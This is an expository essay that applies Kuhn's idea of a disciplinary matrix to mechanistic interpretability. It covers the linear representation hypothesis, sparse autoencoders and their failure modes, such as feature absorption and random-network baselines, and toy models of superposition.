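# Mechanistic interpretability as the part of AI alignment closest to a complete disciplinary matrix

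## Kuhn's four components and a test for each

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out how neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, carry out their computations. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode, the outline programmers write before the actual code. Other ways of interpreting networks are less ambitious, and some only compare inputs with outputs.

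A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The weights come from training, which starts with random values and adjusts them slightly, over a huge number of examples, in whatever direction improves the outputs. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given point while processing an input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anyone who has the network can read all these numbers exactly, but nothing in the network indicates what they represent.

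Most of today's language models are transformers, networks that process text in small pieces called tokens. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds the result of its computation back in, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. Attention heads in each layer move information from one token to another. For example, at the word "she", a head might bring over information from a name earlier in the sentence. Blocks of ordinary neurons process each token separately. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the final state of the residual stream.

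Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, supplied most of the vocabulary for asking whether the people who study these networks form a settled science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls a year he spent among social scientists, whose open disagreements about legitimate problems and methods surprised him. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions, yet astronomers and chemists seldom argued over them. He attributed this to shared "paradigms", recognized achievements that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions.

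### From "paradigm" to "disciplinary matrix"

James Conant, the Harvard president who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science, worried about the word "paradigm" even before Kuhn's book came out. In a June 1961 letter quoted in Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, he feared that readers would dismiss Kuhn as a man who used the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything".

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who worked in the computer sciences and admired Kuhn, made the most careful complaint about the word "paradigm". She counted at least twenty-one senses of it in his book, among them a myth, a textbook, an analogy, a machine-tool factory and an anomalous pack of cards. Her essay, *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), sorts them into three groups. Metaphysical paradigms are whole ways of seeing the world. Sociological paradigms are the habits that a community takes over from a past achievement.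 Artefact paradigms are things people use to solve problems, such as a tool, an instrument or a classic text.

Masterman thought the artefact sense of "paradigm" had to be the basic one, because nobody can solve a puzzle with a world-view alone, which is what Kuhn's critics had taken him to mean. The sociological sense is circular because it defines a paradigm as a finished achievement, yet that achievement has to grow up around a paradigm that already exists. In her account, a new science starts with a trick that works and the insight that it applies in the field. The theory usually comes much later.

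Kuhn knew Masterman's argument before it was published, and he conceded much of it in his 1969 postscript to a new edition. He gives her count of the senses of "paradigm" as twenty-two and blames most of the variety on his own inconsistent style. He also admitted that he had defined terms circularly, since a paradigm was what the members of a scientific community share and a scientific community was the people who share a paradigm. His solution was to identify the community first, by looking at people's training, what they read, which conferences they attend and whom they cite, and then to ask what its members have in common.

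Kuhn proposed the name "disciplinary matrix" for everything the practitioners of a discipline have in common. He chose "disciplinary" because it belongs to those practitioners, and "matrix" because it consists of ordered elements of various sorts. One element is the concrete solved problem that people use as a pattern for solving others. Kuhn had originally chosen the word "paradigm" because of this element, which he renamed the exemplar.

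### The four components

**Symbolic generalizations** are the formulas, or statements easily written as formulas, that a community uses without argument. Kuhn's examples include f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), Ohm's law I = V/R (current equals voltage divided by resistance) and the rule that elements combine in constant proportion by weight. The community can apply logic and mathematics to these generalizations.

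Kuhn calls f = ma a law-sketch because physicists rarely calculate with it in that form. For a body in free fall, it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s is the distance. For a simple pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). For two oscillators that pull on each other, it becomes a pair of equations, one of which is m₁(d²s₁/dt²) + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d). For a gyroscope, the resemblance to f = ma is hard to see. Physicists share few rules for getting from the sketch to the version a new problem needs.

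A community can agree on the symbols and on very little else. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn says that a shared commitment to f = ma, taken by itself, means only that nobody objects when a colleague writes down the four symbols and starts to calculate. It doesn't settle how the symbols attach to forces and masses in the laboratory.

The same essay uses Ohm's law to show how a formula can be part law and part definition. Suppose an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone before her and finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes. If physicists define resistance as that ratio, Ohm's law cannot fail, and she has discovered that resistance changes with voltage. If they instead measure resistance independently, with a Wheatstone bridge circuit, she has discovered an exception to Ohm's law. The same readings will lead to different follow-up experiments depending on which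 approach physicists take. Kuhn suspected that every scientific revolution involves giving up some formula that had served partly as a definition.

**Models** are shared pictures of what the objects of study are, or are like. They range from helpful analogies to beliefs about what exists. Kuhn's analogies include treating gas molecules as tiny elastic billiard balls in random motion and an electric circuit as a steady flow of liquid. An example of a belief about what exists is that heat is the kinetic energy of a body's particles. Both kinds of model supply a group's preferred metaphors, and so help determine what its members accept as an explanation, which puzzles they regard as unsolved, and how much each puzzle matters. For example, someone who pictures a gas as billiard balls will want to know how often the balls collide, and will be satisfied with an answer about collisions.

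**Values** are standards for judging predictions and whole theories. Predictions should be accurate and preferably quantitative. Theories should let people formulate and solve puzzles, and where possible they should be simple, consistent and compatible with other accepted theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists the five values Kuhn named in 1977: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. In the postscript, Kuhn adds that science "should (or need not) be socially useful". He leaves open whether science should be useful, but a research field that exists largely for the sake of safety can hardly do so.

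Values are shared more widely than formulas or models, and chemists and astronomers have many in common. But people who share a value may apply it differently. Einstein found an inconsistency in the early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr and others expected it to be resolved. Kuhn thought such differences were useful because they spread the risk among scientists. Research would stop if every scientist treated every awkward result as an emergency, but some have to do so at times or no theory would be replaced.

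**Exemplars** are the solved problems from which newcomers learn a field. Every physicist starts with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and Kepler's orbits, and with instruments such as the calorimeter. Kuhn notes that science students often understand a chapter perfectly and then cannot do the problems at the end. The difficulty goes away when they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Seeing such similarities lets them get from f = ma to the equation for the pendulum, and Kuhn thought that students learn to do this much more by solving problems than by learning rules.

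Kuhn gives a historical case in which scientists used examples to carry a method from one problem to the next. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another slope, however steep, and he came to see this as like the swing of a pendulum whose whole weight sits at one point. Christiaan Huygens then tackled real pendulums, whose weight is spread out, by imagining each one as a group of Galileo's point pendulums that separate in mid-swing. Each piece rises on its own, but their common centre of gravity rises only to the height from which it fell. Daniel Bernoulli treated water running out of a tank in the same way, drop by drop, and found the long-sought speed of the jet without using Newton's laws.

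According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to approach them, and serves as the standard for judging proposed solutions. Exemplars also distinguish one specialty from another. Physicists who study solids and physicists who study fields both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but they share only its elementary applications.

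### Normal science, anomaly and crisis

Research that takes a disciplinary matrix for granted is normal science, which Kuhn describes as puzzle-solving. A puzzle in his sense has a solution that the solver can count on, and rules that limit what qualifies as one. A jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes, a cure for cancer and a lasting peace are not puzzles in this sense, because they may have no solution. Kuhn adds that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that its members cannot state with the tools they have.

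An anomaly is a result that resists solution within the matrix. Most anomalies do no lasting harm. For sixty years after Newton, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong.

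A crisis is a widespread loss of confidence caused by anomalies. An anomaly is more likely to cause one if it touches a basic generalization, blocks something of practical importance (the calendar, in Copernicus's time) or has lasted too long. Rival versions of the theory then multiply, and researchers start to doubt even solutions they had accepted. Some crises end when researchers solve the problem within normal science. In others, they leave the problem for a later generation, or a new theory replaces the old one.

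### What "complete" can mean

Kuhn never says what would make a disciplinary matrix complete, so there is no official list to check a field against. He introduces exemplars as the last kind of element he will discuss but "not the only other kind", and he declines to attempt a full list. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* he names only three components and leaves out values.

The components also don't all have to be strong. Taxonomists do normal science with hardly any formulas. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared basic tools (constant proportions, multiple proportions and combining weights) that had become common property through John Dalton's atomic theory, but they still argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn considered them a community all the same. He says that how much members need to agree on depends on what the community does.

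"Complete" can therefore reasonably mean only that a community has some form of each of the four components and that together they keep puzzle-solving going. This is a matter of degree, so one field can be closer to complete than another.

Looking for the four components in mechanistic interpretability could set the bar too low, because some candidate for each will always turn up. In 1962 Kuhn wrote as if a young science had no paradigm and then acquired one. Bereska and Gavves follow that usage when they call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" because its central notion, the feature (roughly, a property of the input that a network represents), remains elusive. By 1969 Kuhn had dropped this way of talking. He now held that even the competing schools of an immature science have formulas, models and exemplars of their own, and he remarked that the only people likely to regret the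 change were those who had taken courage from finding paradigms in their own field. When a science matures, he argued, its matrix begins to identify challenging puzzles, give clues to their solution and guarantee that a clever enough researcher will succeed.

### Four questions

Kuhn left no procedure for settling such cases. He distrusted attempts to reduce what a community shares to a set of rules, and he might well have disliked a checklist. The following test is a construction from his text and not his own. It puts four questions to each component:

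1. Is there an item of this kind that members of the field share?
2. Do they use it without arguing for it?
3. Does it supply puzzles and decide what counts as a solution?
4. Do people share it across laboratories and universities?

The question about argument comes from Kuhn's definition of symbolic generalizations, and it fits them best. It has to be read more loosely for values, because two people may both take accuracy for granted and still disagree about whether a given result is accurate enough. For models, the test is whether people work with the picture, whether or not they think it is literally true. The question about puzzles matters most, because it separates a mature matrix from what the members of a school share. The question about laboratories and universities reflects Kuhn's view that mature communities have few rival schools and relatively unanimous professional judgement.

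Nineteenth-century chemistry shows how the test works. The law of constant proportion passes every question because chemists used it routinely, it gave them the problem of determining atomic weights, and it limited which analytical results they would accept. Belief in atoms fails the question about argument, but chemistry still functioned. A field can therefore fail one question and still have a disciplinary matrix, though that part of the matrix is loose.

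Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century did worse. There were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One school thought of it as a fluid, which gave its members a good puzzle, how to bottle it. Their attempts led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Within that school, the model passed on the first three questions. It failed on the fourth because other electricians started from attraction and repulsion and had different facts to explain.

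Benjamin Franklin's account of the jar won over most electricians, but in 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians stayed divided on the point for many years. They soon concluded, however, that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides went on using Franklin's theory. The dispute did the field little harm because, unlike the earlier one between the schools, it did not change which problems electricians worked on or which solutions they accepted.

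## Features as directions and the sparse dictionaries built on them

The formula in mechanistic interpretability that comes closest to f = ma describes an activation as a sum of features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, write it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is an activation, a list of n numbers. Each direction dᵢ is a list of n numbers scaled to have length 1, and the constant b is also a list of n numbers. The directions and b stay the same for every input. The strength fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or above, that measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. There are m features, often many more than n (researchers call this superposition), but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input.

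Suppose an activation has only two numbers and b = (0.5, 1). Let d₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for French text and d₂ = (0, 1) the direction for legal text. A French contract with strengths 3 and 4 has the activation (0.5, 1) + 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) = (3.5, 5). Now suppose there is a third direction, d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), for French legal text. The same activation is also (0.5, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8). Both sums are exact, so the activation alone doesn't determine which to use. With more directions than dimensions, the formula needs an extra requirement to give a single answer. The usual requirement is sparsity, using as few features as possible for each input.

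### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. The idea predates today's language models. In 2013, researchers found that they could do arithmetic with the vectors, or lists of numbers, that networks had learned for words, so that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but less than 30% on a larger one.

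Lee and colleagues also counted the new papers that use the hypothesis by name: 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. When they sorted the literature by how each paper uses the hypothesis, by far the largest group assumed it in order to justify a method, much as Kuhn's physicists treat f = ma.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the hypothesis a formal version in 2023. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, and they distinguish three claims about it:

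- The differences between the words in all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, which for a single direction means that they point the same way.
- A linear probe can measure the concept. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights trained on labelled examples.
- Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. Researchers call this steering.

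Their mathematics concerns the last step of a language model. The model gives each possible next token y a score, λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x and γ(y) is a list of numbers for that token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these probabilities do not fully determine the geometry. For any invertible matrix A and any constant list γ₀, we can replace γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The matrices cancel in the new score, leaving λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ₀. The subtracted part is the same for every token, so no probability changes. But the angles between directions can change, so calling two concepts "at right angles" is meaningful only after someone chooses A.

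Park and colleagues choose the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. With this choice, which they call the causal inner product, their three claims fit together. Lee and colleagues point to two weaknesses. The proofs cover only the last layer, although probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Also, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so finding right angles is weaker evidence than it looks.

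Most of the support for the hypothesis is experimental. Linear probes have found directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places and, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) recounts, for whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Steering can test whether the network does. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model's answers focused more on the bridge.

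There is also reason to expect features to be directions, because networks consist largely of weighted sums, which can read and write a direction with little computation. Still, not all the information in a model takes this form. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a linear map led from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive. Linear relations appeared where the training text often mentioned the two items together.

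### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns the directions and the strengths from the activations alone, and it follows almost directly from the formula. The encoder guesses the strengths from an activation:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Wₑ is a matrix of weights, bₑ is a list of constants that can act as thresholds, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so that no strength is below zero. The decoder then puts the guessed strengths z back into the formula:

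x̂ = b + W_d z

The columns of W_d are the directions d₁ to dₘ, which together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a number λ (unrelated to the λ(x) above). The penalty adds up the strengths instead of counting the non-zero ones because training works by small adjustments, and a count does not change smoothly. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

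Both ways of writing the French contract have zero reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for "French" plus "legal" and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for "French legal text". The loss is therefore lower with the combined entry, whether or not the network treats French and law as separate.

Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries most closely. One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the entry made Arabic tokens less likely in the output. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar entry. The neuron that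 best matched the entry responded to a mixture of languages.

A member of the team then scored a sample of entries and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons, and a score above 8 meant an item was quite easy to interpret. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions. With one of the largest dictionaries, it kept 94.5%. The team remained agnostic about whether networks are really made of features or features are a convenient description.

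At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned directions were easier to interpret than several baselines, most clearly in early layers. Researchers soon trained autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### Circles and onions

The formula gives each feature one direction and one strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They define a feature as any function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some set. A feature with several numbers is reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a place's location is reducible.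 A position on a circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the other.

Researchers grouped similar dictionary entries from autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both small by current standards, and found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months of the year around another. To see whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation.

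Engels and colleagues repair the formula by letting each fᵢ be a short list of numbers and replacing each direction with a matrix Vᵢ, so that x is a sum of terms Vᵢfᵢ(x). The change is small. The old formula can describe a point on a circle as a sum of two directions, but neither direction means anything by itself.

Even the circle of weekdays may be less of an exception than it seemed. In Mistral, the activation for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed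 the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the direction for one of them, much as it would if a single feature had weakened. This result is closer to the original formula, although seven directions that share a plane are hardly independent. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

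Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that fits the formula less easily. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep all their memory in a single list of numbers, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly. The researchers then tried to swap a token in the memory, under three assumptions about how the network stores tokens, and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the share of successful swaps.

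| Assumed code | 48 numbers in memory | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the smallest networks only the last assumption works. These networks store every token in the same space and use magnitude to mark its position, so the tokens are nested like the layers of an onion and any direction cuts through several layers. This refutes the claim that networks represent everything as directions. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because linear codes appeared as soon as the memory had room for them.

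### Splitting, absorption and composite entries

The dictionaries pose other difficulties. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 and then to 16,384 entries, the entries for base64 (a way of writing data as text) increased from one to three to many more. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of true features.

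*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats some splitting as harmless. An entry for words that start with L may divide into one for the capital letter and one for the small letter, and both are easy to recognize. The paper reports a worse problem in an autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S but did not activate on "short", where an entry for that specific word represented the first letter instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" entry's direction, that entry no longer affected how the model spelled the word.

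They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the loss function, which penalizes total strength. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for whatever else is specific to "short", with p and c at right angles. Representing "short" with separate entries for p and c takes a strength of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A merged entry that points along p + c rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The merged entry therefore reduces the penalty without losing accuracy, provided that the S entry switches off for "short".

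Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. The toy model obeys the formula exactly, so absorption is evidence against the sparsity penalty, not against the linear representation hypothesis. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to reliably detect, for example, deceptive behaviour, because an entry that looks right may miss cases without anyone noticing.

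Dictionary entries can also be composites, like the one for French legal text. Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions a first one had found. It broke an entry for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes such results to mean that some superposition remains inside the dictionary.

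Several fixes from 2026 change the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy of general and specific features into the dictionary. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a model with two dictionary entries, that penalizing each input separately favours splitting and absorption over the correct answer. It adds a penalty across many inputs to encourage each entry to represent one complete feature.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) changes the network itself, so that few neurons are active at once. Bricken and colleagues had given up on this approach, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must distinguish four equally likely cases. If the neuron responds to only one case, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two unrelated cases, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the ambiguous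 neuron, because its loss is lower. Large gains are evidently still possible in practice. In *Sparse Transformer*, a language model's descriptions of the neurons predicted their behaviour with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width and 0.5 for guessing.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries are more stable than their reputation suggests. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from some dictionary, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations well. They prove that a smaller dictionary can be exact only if some inputs need at least twice as many features. In this sense the original features are atoms. It follows that larger autoencoders, with a suitable level of sparsity, should recover a longer list of the most common atoms.

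The theory makes predictions that could have failed, and Peng and colleagues found support for them in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly produced no shared features. Some general features that disappeared as dictionaries grew came back in the largest ones. However, Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in larger dictionaries when they studied autoencoders for a language model, so it remains open whether larger dictionaries would fix the problem in language models.

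### Random networks and random directions

If a dictionary shows what a network has learned, a dictionary built from a network that has learned nothing should be poor. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model wrote a description of each sampled entry and then used it to judge where in a text the entry was active.

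The descriptions worked about as well for many of the random networks as for the trained ones. They were nearly useless for a control in which each occurrence of a token received fresh random noise. One possible explanation is that text already consists of sparse, recognizable pieces, which a random network passes on mostly intact.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They got many entries for single tokens and others that they could not interpret, and concluded that training creates richer features. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks in small models than in large ones. They too found different kinds of features. Entries from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should, while those in random networks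 stayed tied to one token or a few. A high score therefore means that an entry is easy to describe, but the entry may still be trivial.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the method again failed on data built to fit the formula. Their artificial activations had 100 numbers each and combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, four leading designs each accounted for 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

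On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or encoder weights stayed at or near their random starting values. One of these versions let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for targeted changes to the model's output, compared with 0.72. The standard scores therefore depend very little on whether an autoencoder has learned the right directions.

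### Law or definition

Kuhn found that Ohm's law could be treated as a law or as a definition, and the same choice arose with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Neel Nanda and colleagues then used linear probes to identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99%.

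If a feature is whatever the network represents linearly, Nanda's team had found the real features, but the linear representation hypothesis is then a definition that no experiment could refute. If the features are the colours of the pieces, fixed before the experiment, the hypothesis is a law that failed for colour and held for ownership. Researchers mostly took the episode as a success, and they had some independent support because editing the network's activations along the new directions changed its moves as expected.

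Researchers have left the choice open because they don't agree on what "feature" means. Bricken and colleagues define features as the basic meaningful directions from which a network builds the others, so features are linear by definition. Engels and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature. Lee and colleagues include any concept that researchers try to measure or manipulate, and Peng and colleagues define features as the atoms of the most economical exact dictionary.

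The hypothesis also has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. The strong version can be shown to be false, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls an especially demanding form of it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because its supporters can always reply that those weren't the features they meant.

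Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data and the largest acceptable error. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear probe stays within that error. Testing the separate claim that the model uses the representation requires an intervention such as steering. These requirements make the hypothesis refutable, but they replace one general law with thousands of local ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis holds in some cases and not in others.

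Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find a further ambiguity in the word "direction". If someone doubles the first number in every activation and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate, the first number of a steering vector must also double, but the first weight of a probe must halve. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of n numbers, and evidence for one need not support the other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise separates the claim that features are represented linearly from the claim that a network can read them linearly.

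None of this would have troubled Kuhn much. The sum of directions works as a law-sketch in his sense because it takes a different form for different problems, such as a probe, a steering vector, a dictionary or a set of matrices. Researchers at Anthropic, MIT, Stanford and Cornell build on it or challenge it, and it gives them many puzzles to solve, including absorption.

The formula is less useful for deciding what counts as a solution. Physicists could measure resistance with a Wheatstone bridge, without assuming Ohm's law. Interpretability researchers have a comparable independent check only where they know the answer in advance, as with Othello boards, the first letters of words and artificial data. For the dictionary entries that an autoencoder learns on its own, they have relied heavily on descriptions, which can score almost as well on random networks, and on steering, which already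 assumes that there is a direction to steer along. Checking whether a feature recurs across dictionaries is a better test because it can fail, but passing it shows only that the feature is stable, not that the network uses it.

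## Superposition and the dispute over what it explains

Networks would be much easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. Some neurons come close, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The most famous example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

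Olah and colleagues denied that neuron 4e:55 was responding to something cats and cars have in common. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make a network much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them could mean 25 different things.

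They proposed superposition as the explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly.

Their evidence was a single circuit in InceptionV1. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. That neuron feeds a group of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and the next layer has no dedicated car neuron. Because the network already had a clean car detector before it mixed the signal with others, the mixing didn't look like an accident. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network saves neurons for other tasks.

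Superposition is a model in Kuhn's sense. If it is right, researchers should study hidden directions in a network's activations rather than individual neurons, and they first have to find those directions. That is the main reason they train sparse autoencoders.

### Five features in two dimensions

One circuit couldn't show that superposition really occurs, because nobody knew what InceptionV1's true features were. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features. Their input x is a list of n feature strengths, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover it:

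h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ for feature i, so h is a sum of directions multiplied by strengths. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x and x′ as small as possible on average, with more weight on the more important features. For a single feature, the output is

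x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference, and it is zero if Wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction. When the interference is negative and feature i is absent, ReLU turns the result into zero and no harm is done. A slightly negative bᵢ also removes small positive interference. Without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues show, a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

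They then gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented all five. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours receive interference of cos 72°, or about 0.31, which a negative constant can mostly cancel. The other two receive cos 144°, or about −0.81, which ReLU removes.

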